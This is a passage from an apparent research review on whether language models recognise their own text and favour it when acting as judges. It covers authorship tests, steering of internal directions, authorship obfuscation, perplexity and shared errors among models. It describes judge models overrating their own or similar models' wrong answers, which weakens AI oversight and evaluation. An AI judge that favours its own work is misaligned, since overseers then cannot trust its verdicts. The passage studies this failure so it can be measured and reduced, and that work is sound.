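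Even the ranking of models depends on the material. Panickssery and colleagues mention an earlier pair test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) that used ten-sentence fables. In that test, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

### Saying yes or no to a single text

When shown a single summary, GPT-4 very rarely identified it as its own, regardless of who had written it, whereas GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to identify any summary as their own.

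*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) ran the yes/no test on ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length. Since only one text in ten was its own, a model could score 90% by always answering no.

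None of the ten models did better than that. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, although longer texts should offer more clues. Most models usually answered no, and DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never identified a text as their own. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 identified nearly half of all the texts as its own, and Gemini did the same for most of the long texts.

The 90% mark is a harsh standard, however. Let h be the share of its own texts that a model claims, and f the share of other models' texts that it claims. With one text in ten its own,

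accuracy = 0.1 × h + 0.9 × (1 − f)

and this exceeds 0.9 only if h is more than nine times f. A model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 10% of the others would clearly have some ability to recognise itself, yet its accuracy would be 87%.

Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it labels a text as its own with the share of its own texts that it identifies. All ten models scored below 30%. A model that labelled every text as its own would score 18%, and one that did so for 30% of its own texts and 10% of the others would score 27%. The results therefore rule out good recognition in this test, but not a weak ability.

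Bai and colleagues say their finding agrees with that of Davidson and colleagues (2024), whose security-oriented tests in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* also showed no sign that models can recognise their own text. They add that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship, to avoid making them seem self-conscious. A model trained that way would fail the yes/no test even if it could recognise its own text.

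### Naming the author

In the naming test, the same ten models chose each text's author from a list of all ten names. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Their answers were far from random, though, as 97.7% of those for the long texts named a GPT or Claude model, while those families had written only 40% of the texts. At most five of the ten models ever named themselves.

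The task is difficult partly because a model must know its own name. In one chain of reasoning, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet. When Bai and colleagues asked GLM who it was, it answered "Claude" half the time. But the other nine models always named their own model family correctly, so confusion about names explains only some of the failure.

Models may also misattribute text because they associate good writing with famous models. Bai and colleagues could read the reasoning of four models, which often treated well-written text as a sign of GPT or Claude, and sometimes of Gemini. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the pattern "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written it, and Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the study. Judging by reputation gives the wrong answer whenever a less famous model writes well.

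### Why the pair test is easier

A model can have useful evidence about whether it wrote a text and still answer "no" every time. Suppose that reading a text gives a model an amount of evidence, s, that it wrote the text. Let s be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for the model's own texts and 0 for other texts.

In the pair test, the model picks the text with the higher s and is right 76% of the time. In the yes/no test, it answers yes when s is above a cut-off. With an even mix of texts, the best cut-off is 0.5, which gives 69% accuracy. A very cautious model with a cut-off of 3 would say yes to 2.3% of its own texts and 0.1% of the others, so its accuracy would be 51%, about the same as guessing. The pair test is also easier because both texts cover the same subject, so a subject that makes any text look familiar raises s for both and doesn't affect the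 choice.

GPT-4's single-text answers in 2024 fit this account. Panickssery and colleagues converted its probabilities of "yes" into pair scores, using the same division as for quality ratings. The average score was 0.71 against one-sentence summaries written by people, even though GPT-4 denied having written nearly every text it was shown. For example, a 5% chance of "yes" for its own summary and 2% for the other would give a score of 0.71, but GPT-4 would answer no to both. The score was only 0.53 against GPT-3.5's summaries, so a high cut-off can't be the whole problem.

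GPT-5's written reasoning in the later study favoured answering no because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which suggests why a model might be so cautious. That is a sensible policy for an assistant, but it makes the yes/no test a poor measure of whether the model can recognise its own text.

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of self-recognition in the hidden states of three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes from a text before it turns them into word probabilities. The hidden states for a model's own texts formed clusters separate from those for texts by people and by ChatGPT. But when asked yes or no whether they had written a text, the three models averaged only 39% to 49% accuracy.

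Zhou and colleagues blame the step from hidden states to words, which discards information. To avoid this loss, they collected hidden states from texts of known authorship and found the main directions in which each group varied. They assigned each new text to the group it matched better, then edited the model's hidden state so that the model gave the corresponding answer. Average accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%.

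Those gains show that the hidden states contain clues to authorship, but the method for turning those clues into an answer came from the labelled examples. An outside program trained on the same texts might do as well. Some of the low scores are also odd. When Qwen3-8B judged a mix of its own texts and ChatGPT's, it was right 33% of the time, so the opposite answers would have been right 67% of the time. Its answers may have depended on who wrote the text, but with the two writers swapped.

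### What chat training adds

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to matter for recognition. Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2025) compared Llama3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, with its base model. (Arjun Panickssery led the 2024 study.) According to Zhou and colleagues, the chat model recognised its own text in a range of tasks, while the base model did no better than chance on single texts from any of four collections.

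Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the chat model's internal activity that controls whether the model claims to have written a text. Adding the direction to the activity makes the model claim authorship, and subtracting it makes the model deny authorship, regardless of who wrote the text. This moves the cut-off without improving the evidence, so a user could not use the direction to get more accurate answers.

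G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a trace of authorship that requires no question at all. They used entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p × log p

An entropy of 0 means the model is certain of the next token. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own chat replies, its median entropy was 0.02. On ordinary web text it was 1.74, about the same as an even choice among six tokens.

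Web text differs from chat replies in many ways, so G. and Lindsey ran a fairer comparison. Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. One model writing more predictable prose cannot explain this result, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

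The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, up to 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The base version showed no difference between its own text and other models' text. After the model was trained on example conversations, a difference appeared, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. Later training on preferences between replies and on tasks with checkable answers widened the difference and extended it to other formats.

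G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, though the term may overstate what the model does. A model's own text consists largely of words to which it assigned high probability, so the text is unsurprising to it, and their experiments indicate that low surprise itself lowers entropy. A model could therefore show low entropy on its own text without representing anything about who wrote it. They also found that models can explicitly recognise when someone else has written part of their reply, but that this ability relies on a different internal mechanism. We therefore can't infer from low entropy on a text how a model will answer the yes/no question.

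### Recognising the assistant's style

At least one chat model is good at recognising its own writing when shown a single text, under the right conditions. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence news summaries and asked whether the author was "Me" or "Someone else". The model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and an average of 0.16 for 20 summaries written by people. Its overall accuracy in that comparison was 90%.

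This result comes from a different comparison than the one in *Know Thyself?*, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Models can tell their own summaries from human ones more easily than from other models' summaries, as the 2024 experiment had already found. Llama also claimed summaries by its own base version about as often as those it had written as an assistant. A judge that claims any text it could plausibly have written will do well when the other summaries are by people, but badly when they are by nine other assistants. The sets were also small, with about 30 summaries for each kind of author.

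G. then had the same model write summaries in 22 roles, such as librarian, philosopher and pirate. The unmodified assistant judged all of them, giving "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. So the model mostly recognises the style of its default assistant character. When it judged in a role, it gave "Me" a higher probability for summaries written in that role than any other judge did, with an average of 0.78.

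Entropy predicted many of these answers. The more uncertain the assistant was when reading a role's text, compared with the model reading it in that role, the less likely it was to claim the text as its own (a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 roles). But low entropy can't be the only cue, because Llama also had very low entropy on famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, and readily denied writing them.

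When G. changed the internal activity linked to entropy, Llama went from claiming almost every summary as its own, whether it or a person had written it, to denying almost every one. The intervention changed how likely the model was to answer "Me" without making it better at telling authors apart, as with the direction that Ackerman and Panickssery found. Most of the effect came from changing the activity on the text before the summary rather than on the summary itself. The wording around a text, and not only the text itself, may therefore affect whether a model claims to have written it, though G. tested this only by altering the model's internal activity.

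### Checking words against earlier intentions

All the tests so far present a text without the process that produced it. Within a single conversation, a model also has access to its own earlier activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use it.

In one example, the experimenter put the unrelated word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When the experimenter repeated the test but inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the model's activity just before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have drawn on its earlier activity.

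Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this behaviour most strongly, but Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. The mechanism also can't work when a judge receives a text in a new prompt, because the activity that accompanied the writing is gone. An agent that checks its work in the same conversation, however, may respond differently to work in its own earlier turns.

### Newer tests and current models

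*AwarenessBench*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), tests 18 models on 15 abilities, including self-recognition. Each model first continues a short passage, and the test pairs its continuation with the one a person wrote. In one task, the model sees a pair labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2 and has to say which entity it is. In the other, it sees a labelled pair and then a new pair, and has to match the new texts to the two entities.

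Guessing scores 50 on these tasks. Li and colleagues report that nearly all the models beat guessing across the abilities tested, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on all 15, so it must have done better than chance at self-recognition. People scored 100 on self-recognition in a pilot. This contributes to their large lead over most models in the benchmark's self-awareness category, because self-recognition is one of only two tasks left in that comparison.

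The design makes it hard to treat the result as evidence that judges recognise their own text. The other text is always written by a human, which is the easiest comparison. A model could also solve the matching task without identifying either text as its own, by detecting that the two share a style, as it might with two essays by another author.

The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. For later models, the safest conclusion is that a model's answer about whether it wrote a text is weak evidence, because training and small internal changes can shift that answer without changing what the model can detect. The entropy results give some reason to expect larger, more heavily trained models to carry a stronger trace of their own authorship, whether or not they report it. To find out whether a particular judge recognises its own work,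 a developer should test it on pairs that set its answers against other assistants' answers to the same prompts, since a good score against human text reveals little about the comparisons a judge usually makes.

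## Does recognising its own text make a model prefer it?

A model judging its own summary could recognise it and still assess it fairly. It could also overrate the summary without recognising it, perhaps because the wording is familiar or the summary makes the point the model would have made. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues proposed that recognition is a cause of self-preference. If so, disguising who wrote a text should make the model judge it more fairly.

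The hypothesis has two versions. The first is that a model which gets better at recognising its own text will show more self-preference overall. The second is that a judge favours a particular summary because it has recognised that summary as its own. Panickssery and colleagues argue for the first and acknowledge that their control experiments can't support the second. But anyone who disguises an answer before a judge sees it is assuming the second.

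### Training models to recognise their summaries

GPT-4 recognised its own summaries better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised theirs, and it also preferred its own more strongly. But these models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that recognition causes the preference. Panickssery and colleagues therefore changed how well a single model recognised its own text and checked whether its preference changed too.

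The experiment used 1,000 news articles each from XSUM, which has one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, which has summaries of three or four short lines. Half of the articles were used for training and half for testing. Some versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained on 2 examples of the pair test, some on 10 and some on 500. Each version was then asked which summary it preferred, a question it had not been trained on.

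The table gives the average scores for GPT-3.5, including three versions that practised a different task.

| What GPT-3.5 practised | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN examples | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Picking the longer CNN summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
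| Picking the CNN summary with more vowels | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Picking the more readable CNN summary | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

As GPT-3.5 got better at recognising its own text, its preference for that text also grew. Training it on one dataset raised its recognition and preference scores on the other. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted preference against recognition for all versions of both models, the points lay roughly along a straight line.

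Llama 2 gives weaker evidence of this pattern than GPT-3.5. After training on 500 XSUM examples, its recognition score on XSUM was 0.45, lower than before training. When its CNN training increased from 2 examples to 500, its recognition score on CNN articles rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59, but its self-preference score fell from 0.70 to 0.50. One of its published scores also looks wrong. A version that learned to always answer "1" should average 0.5 when each pair is shown in both orders, but its recognition score on CNN articles is 0.949, even though the text it chose changed with the order in more than 97% of pairs.

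### Do recognition and preference match on single pairs?

Panickssery and colleagues also compared the two scores article by article, using Kendall's τ. Take any two articles. If the model is more confident of recognising its summary of the first, does it also prefer that summary more strongly? Ignoring ties,

τ = share of article pairs that match − share that don't

Before training, τ was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 on XSUM, which means that about 70% of the article pairs matched, and 0.73 for Llama 2. After training on 500 XSUM examples, GPT-3.5's τ rose to 0.74 on XSUM and from 0.37 to 0.82 on CNN. Panickssery and colleagues say that τ did not change meaningfully as recognition improved, which describes Llama 2 better than GPT-3.5.

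Even with these correlations, a model could often prefer its own text without recognising it. On CNN articles, the untrained GPT-4 preferred its own summary in both presentation orders for 87.7% of pairs but identified it in both orders for only 59.5%. So in at least 28% of pairs, GPT-4 consistently preferred its own summary without consistently identifying it.

### What the control tasks rule out

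Training might change a model's preferences for reasons unrelated to recognition, for instance by making its answers more decisive. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues trained other versions of the two models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. These versions' scores fell along the same line as those of the recognition-trained models, so the researchers concluded that the training procedure had not created the link between recognition and preference.

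The fixed and random answers are weak controls. A model that ignores the summaries scores 0.5 for both recognition and preference, so it falls on the line whether or not the hypothesis is true.

The other tasks are more informative, but they suggest a less interesting explanation for the line. After learning to pick the longer CNN summary, GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference. Perhaps it kept picking the longer summary regardless of the prompt, and its own summaries were usually shorter. This is plausible because the prompts all have the same layout and require a reply of "1" or "2". Training GPT-3.5 on length, vowels or readability, with two collections for training and two for testing, gives 12 results. Recognition and preference differ by less than 0.05 in 11 of them.

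The same habit could produce the main result, since a model that has learned to pick its own summary may keep picking it when asked which summary it prefers. Recognition and preference would then rise together because the model was answering both questions the same way. Asking the recognition-trained models which summary is longer would help settle this, because a model with this habit would pick its own there too.

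### Could preference cause recognition instead?

Better writing can't explain why training improved the models' ability to recognise their own summaries. If training had improved the summaries, the models might have recognised them by their quality, so Panickssery and colleagues had judges compare summaries from the trained models with summaries from the originals. They left out trained models whose writing had broken down (some produced only the characters "1" and "2"). The average preference for the trained models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below even, and it exceeded 0.51 in only 22% of the combinations of judge and collection.

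But a model could also guess that it wrote whichever summary it thinks is better, much as the models in the naming test credited good writing to GPT and Claude. Preference would then cause recognition without any improvement in the writing, and the 0.46 figure is not evidence for or against this explanation.

Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove their hypothesis, and that proof would require tools that did not exist at the time for examining a model's internal mechanisms. They add that more controls would help only up to a point. If a model recognises its own text by its length, for example, a link between length and preference would not count against the hypothesis.

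Some of these tools now exist, including the internal direction for claiming authorship that Ackerman and Nina Panickssery describe in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024). *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used similar directions to change a judge model's preference for its own XSUM summaries, whether or not the judge knew who had written them. This shows that an intervention can change the preference, but not that recognition causes it. A direct test would change recognition inside the model and measure whether the preference changes too.

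### Telling the judge who wrote what

Labelling is a simpler intervention because it changes the stated author but not the text. In another part of the 2024 study, Panickssery and colleagues added a source name in brackets after each summary, using either the correct names or swapped ones. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the label. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46.

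On CNN articles, swapping the names lowered GPT-4's preference only from 0.94 to 0.89, and GPT-3.5's from 0.46 to 0.40. Llama 2's scores were almost identical with correct and swapped names on both collections. GPT-4's CNN result fits the hypothesis poorly, because GPT-4 still strongly preferred the summary it had written when the rival summary was labelled as its own. Either the label did not change which summary GPT-4 recognised as its own, or its preference on these articles had little to do with authorship.

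The XSUM result has its own weakness. A judge might favour a summary labelled "GPT-4" because it associates the name with good work. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name "Claude" raised scores from several judges, not only Claude.

Chae and colleagues asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to each make 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story ingredients. The same models then scored the selections, with the names removed, from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models had written nothing, so no judge could favour its own writing style. A simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

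In the blind round, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that used the same two scores for most selections. The advantage for a judge's own selections then shrank to 0.003 points.

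For the labelled round, they matched selections that a judge had scored almost equally when blind. The judge then saw one selection at a time, with a label presenting it either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The average scores were:

| Who really chose the items | Label: own selection | Label: another model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

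The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the model that actually made the selection made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with their blind scores, six of them raised selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered those labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered those labelled as another model's more.

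Chae and colleagues repeated the test with full-length research proposals that another model had rewritten in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Simple favouritism would not lower any score, so the label may also change what a judge expects of the work.

These experiments show that naming an author can change a judge's verdict. They are weaker evidence about blind comparisons, where the judge would have to identify the author itself. Chae and colleagues speculate that self-preference vanished in the blind round because the judges could not recognise their selections, but the lack of any familiar prose might explain it equally well.

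### Hiding the author

If models prefer their own text because they recognise it, disguising the text so that they can't recognise it should weaken the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Five models each gave an answer and a short reason for it, then judged their own answers against those of the other models. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the judge picked the same answer whichever came first. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between recognising it and preferring it was 0.63.

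An outside model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. After this change, the five judges chose their own wrong answers less often and recognised their answers less often.

Two checks suggest that the synonyms did not work by making the answers worse. Thirty people compared original and edited versions of 500 answers, and the results showed no difference in quality. The same edits also affected judges much less when both answers came from other models.

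Results for four further judges make it less certain that recognition is the reason:

| Judge | Recognition of own answers, before and after | Correct verdicts when its own answer is wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3%, 7.1% | 26.8%, 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.0%, 65.9% | 28.8%, 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2%, 72.9% | 28.3%, 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2%, 42.8% | 60.6%, 63.9% |

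All four judges changed in the predicted directions, but the sizes of the changes don't fit the prediction. Mistral-Small improved most as a judge, although its recognition had little room to fall because it identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time. Before the edit, it chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in about 73% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because the recognition figure covers all pairs, while the 73% covers only pairs where its answer was wrong. Still, Mistral-Small seems to have preferred many answers that it did not recognise as its own.

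Results on code are similar. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model rewrite faulty Python solutions by two Llama models in a different style, checking that each program still produced the same output on the tests. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty code with correct code from GPT-3.5, it chose correctly 23% of the time before the rewriting and 55% after, while its recognition of its own code stayed at about 14%. Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts against a small Mistral model did not improve, while its recognition rose from 33% to 56%. Some of these figures probably rest on only a few dozen pairs or fewer, so they can't rule out a link between recognition and verdicts, but they don't show the two changing together.

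Disguising a judge's own text can also make the judge lose some of its correct votes for itself. Replacing words with synonyms raised overall accuracy on the reading questions for six of the nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Mahbub and Feng consider synonym replacement safer than changing the model internally, as *Breaking the Mirror* did. They report that the internal change reversed about half of a judge's correct votes for its own text.

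### When a thorough disguise backfires

Recognition and self-preference both increased when Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They had expected this to work better than a partial disguise, because with no difference in style left, the judge should have found its own answer harder to recognise and favoured it less.

Their explanation is that the judge could still tell the answers apart by their content. Suppose the judge would answer B to a question, while the rival has correctly answered C. Rewriting the case for C in the judge's style doesn't change the answer the judge would give. When asked which answer it wrote, the judge can pick the one for B because it agrees with it, so the test no longer measures whether the judge recognises its own text.

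A reader made a similar point in a comment on Panickssery and colleagues' forum summary of their study, arguing that a model can favour its own answers without recognising them. To evaluate an answer, a judge has to answer the question itself, at least implicitly, and then compare the two. Two runs of one model are more likely to agree than runs of two different models, just as a person asked the same question twice will often give the same answer.

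To separate style from belief, Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's original choice with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct choice with a reason written by the judge. The three larger models became more likely to pick the rival's choice when it came with their own reasoning, while the two smaller models became less likely to. Style, or at least something in the larger models' own reasoning, can therefore outweigh belief. This isn't necessarily favouritism, because a stronger model may write a better argument for the correct answer than the rival did.

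### When the original preference turns negative

The 2024 study also claimed that the models' self-preference was greater than the quality of their summaries justified. In the published version, Panickssery and colleagues supported this claim with 900 comparisons by human readers, who preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by a wider margin. This doesn't show that GPT-4 overrated them because they were its own, since it might have overrated any fluent summary by a language model just as much.

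The Evaluator Quality Baseline tests that possibility. When Roytburg and colleagues applied it to the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the substitutes over their own losing summaries, so their undeserved self-preference became negative.

The substitutes for GPT-4 came from newer and probably better models, which may explain some of this. That explanation is weaker for GPT-3.5, because its substitutes came from models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

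This undermines the claim that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were biased towards their own summaries before fine-tuning. It doesn't refute the fine-tuning correlation, which concerns how preference changes when recognition changes. A model could start with no undeserved preference for its own summaries, or even a bias against them, and still come to favour them after being fine-tuned to recognise them. Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline only to models that hadn't been fine-tuned, so we don't know whether fine-tuning produces a preference that exceeds it.

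They also applied it to Mahbub and Feng's reading questions, this time with more than 2,000 wrong answers for each judge. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured their own wrong answers less than the substitutes, by 7.6 and 6.5 points, while Llama-4-Scout favoured its own more, by 6.5 points. The two smaller judges therefore showed no favouritism on these questions for a disguise to remove, but the larger one showed some. This agrees with Mahbub and Feng's view that it is mainly larger models that persist in favouring their own wrong answers.

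### From recognition to preference to wrong judgment

There is fairly good evidence that a model's belief about who wrote a text affects its preference, at least when the model is told the author. When Chae and colleagues changed only the authorship label, all ten judges responded in the same direction, though the size of the effect varied and its direction reversed for feasibility.

It is plausible but unproven that recognising its own text makes a model prefer it in a blind comparison. The fine-tuning result may come from models that answered every question the same way. Editing a judge's own text does reduce its preference for that text, but preference doesn't change in step with recognition. Familiar wording and shared beliefs could produce both recognition and preference.

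Preference does lead to wrong judgments, but it explains few of the errors. In the four other judges that Mahbub and Feng tested, the synonyms removed between 4% and 9% of the votes for the judge's own wrong answers. Hiding authorship more effectively might remove more, since recognition barely fell. But it cannot correct a mistake that the judge would make again. An agent that forgot the customer filter when it wrote the invoice download would probably overlook it again, even if it thought someone else had written the code.

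## What else could make a model favour its own work?

A judge can favour its own work without identifying the author. The wording may be familiar, or the judge may make the same mistake as the work or share preferences with other models that had similar training. These causes often act together, and researchers can't tell them apart from a single verdict. But they should produce different results when researchers change the text, the author or the judge.

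### Familiar wording

A model's own text tends to be unsurprising to it, as the entropy experiments indicated. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. Let p₁ be the probability the model gives to the first token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second after reading the first, and so on up to the last token, number N. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a judge reads "The filter works perfectly", with each word counting as one token, and gives the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and 0.01^(−1/4) is about 3.2. On average, the judge was as surprised as if each word had been one of 3.2 equally likely options. If the text had ended with "now" and the judge had given that word a probability of 0.4, the perplexity would be about 2.2. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text the model could predict with certainty. (Unlike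 entropy, perplexity depends on which token actually comes next.)

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested whether a preference for low-perplexity text could account for self-preference. The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. For each of eight judges, the study first compared how often the judge agreed with votes for its own answer and how often it agreed with votes for the other model's. GPT-4 had the largest gap, agreeing with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them.

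Careless voting may explain part of that gap. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so mistaken votes would make up a larger share of its 278 losses than of its wins. A good judge would correctly disagree with those mistaken votes.

Wataoka and colleagues used six judges in their main test, leaving out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because those models did not expose the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. They calculated each judge's perplexity for the two answers in a pair, grouped the pairs by the difference, and compared the judge's choices with the human votes in each group. Four of the six judges (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and a Pythia model from the OpenAssistant project) favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did.

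If familiarity fully explains self-preference, authorship should make no difference when texts are equally predictable to the judge. The researchers tested this by separating the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, the four judges favoured an answer about as often when another model had written it as when they had. All the judges also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to their own answers than to other models' answers. For those four, a preference for familiar wording would therefore be enough to produce self-preference.

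But they are small models from 2023, and they don't include GPT-4, which had the largest bias. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did, but the collection contained no rated answers by those models, so nobody could compare how they judged their own text with how they judged other text.

The experiment also did not change perplexity while keeping everything else the same. A text may have low perplexity because its phrasing is conventional or because it gives the answer the judge would give. If the judge would answer "14", for example, then "14" is a likely token. Experiments that hide the author have the same problem. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words with synonyms, they probably raised the text's perplexity as well as making it harder to recognise, so either change could explain their result.

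GPT-4's errors may have a different source. When one user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, whereas GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, both preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model may favour answers that follow the policies it has learned, which is closer to applying a rule about good answers than to preferring familiar wording.

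Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a long answer contains an error. In an answer of 300 tokens, making one token a hundred times less likely raises the perplexity by only about 1.5%. A program that ignores the customer filter can therefore have almost the same perplexity as one that applies it.

### Shared mistakes

A judge that makes the same mistake as the solver will tend to mark the wrong answer as right, whoever wrote it. Suppose the solver and the judge each get 20% of questions wrong when answering independently. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of questions. If they are the same model and always fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 20%. Two runs of one model differ somewhat, so the overlap is usually below 20%.

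To accept a wrong answer, the judge must also arrive at that answer or at least find it convincing. If each question had four equally tempting wrong answers, two independent models would give the same wrong answer on only 1% of questions. On another 3%, both would be wrong but give different answers, and the judge would reject the other model's answer because it didn't match its own. Two runs of the same model would agree on wrong answers more often, so a judge could show undeserved self-preference even if it treated its own answers and another model's alike.

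Measuring how often models share mistakes is harder than counting how often they agree, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that both models would choose the same option. Chance agreement is what two independent models would reach if they put the same average probability on the correct option as the real models do. For two models that each put 0.8 on the correct option of a four-option question, it is

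0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653

The second term covers cases where both models happen to choose the same wrong option out of three. If the models actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, that also make sense without the options. They had 39 models answer each question with and without the options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct solutions.

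All nine judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Accurate models also resemble capable judges more, so part of the 0.84 correlation reflects deserved scores. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The effect of similarity was greater for the smaller judges but remained significant for all nine.

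This is good evidence that judges overrate models like themselves, but weaker evidence that shared mistakes are the reason. The correlation compares each model's average marks, so it doesn't show whether a judge accepted a particular wrong answer because it would have made the same error. Models that choose the same wrong options may also write in similar ways, and because the judges were reading free text, they may have been responding to the style.

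If shared mistakes cause the bias, a judge should accept the same wrong answer from any source, and its favouritism should disappear on questions it can answer correctly. Roytburg and colleagues came close to testing the first prediction by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. The excess preference fell for Qwen2.5-72B but rose for Llama-3.3-70B, so agreement on the final answer can't explain all of it.

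The overlap in errors may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and also found more overlap between accurate models, as well as between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. One possible reason for the link with accuracy is that some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models may be more likely to choose those even if they have little else in common.

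### Shared origin

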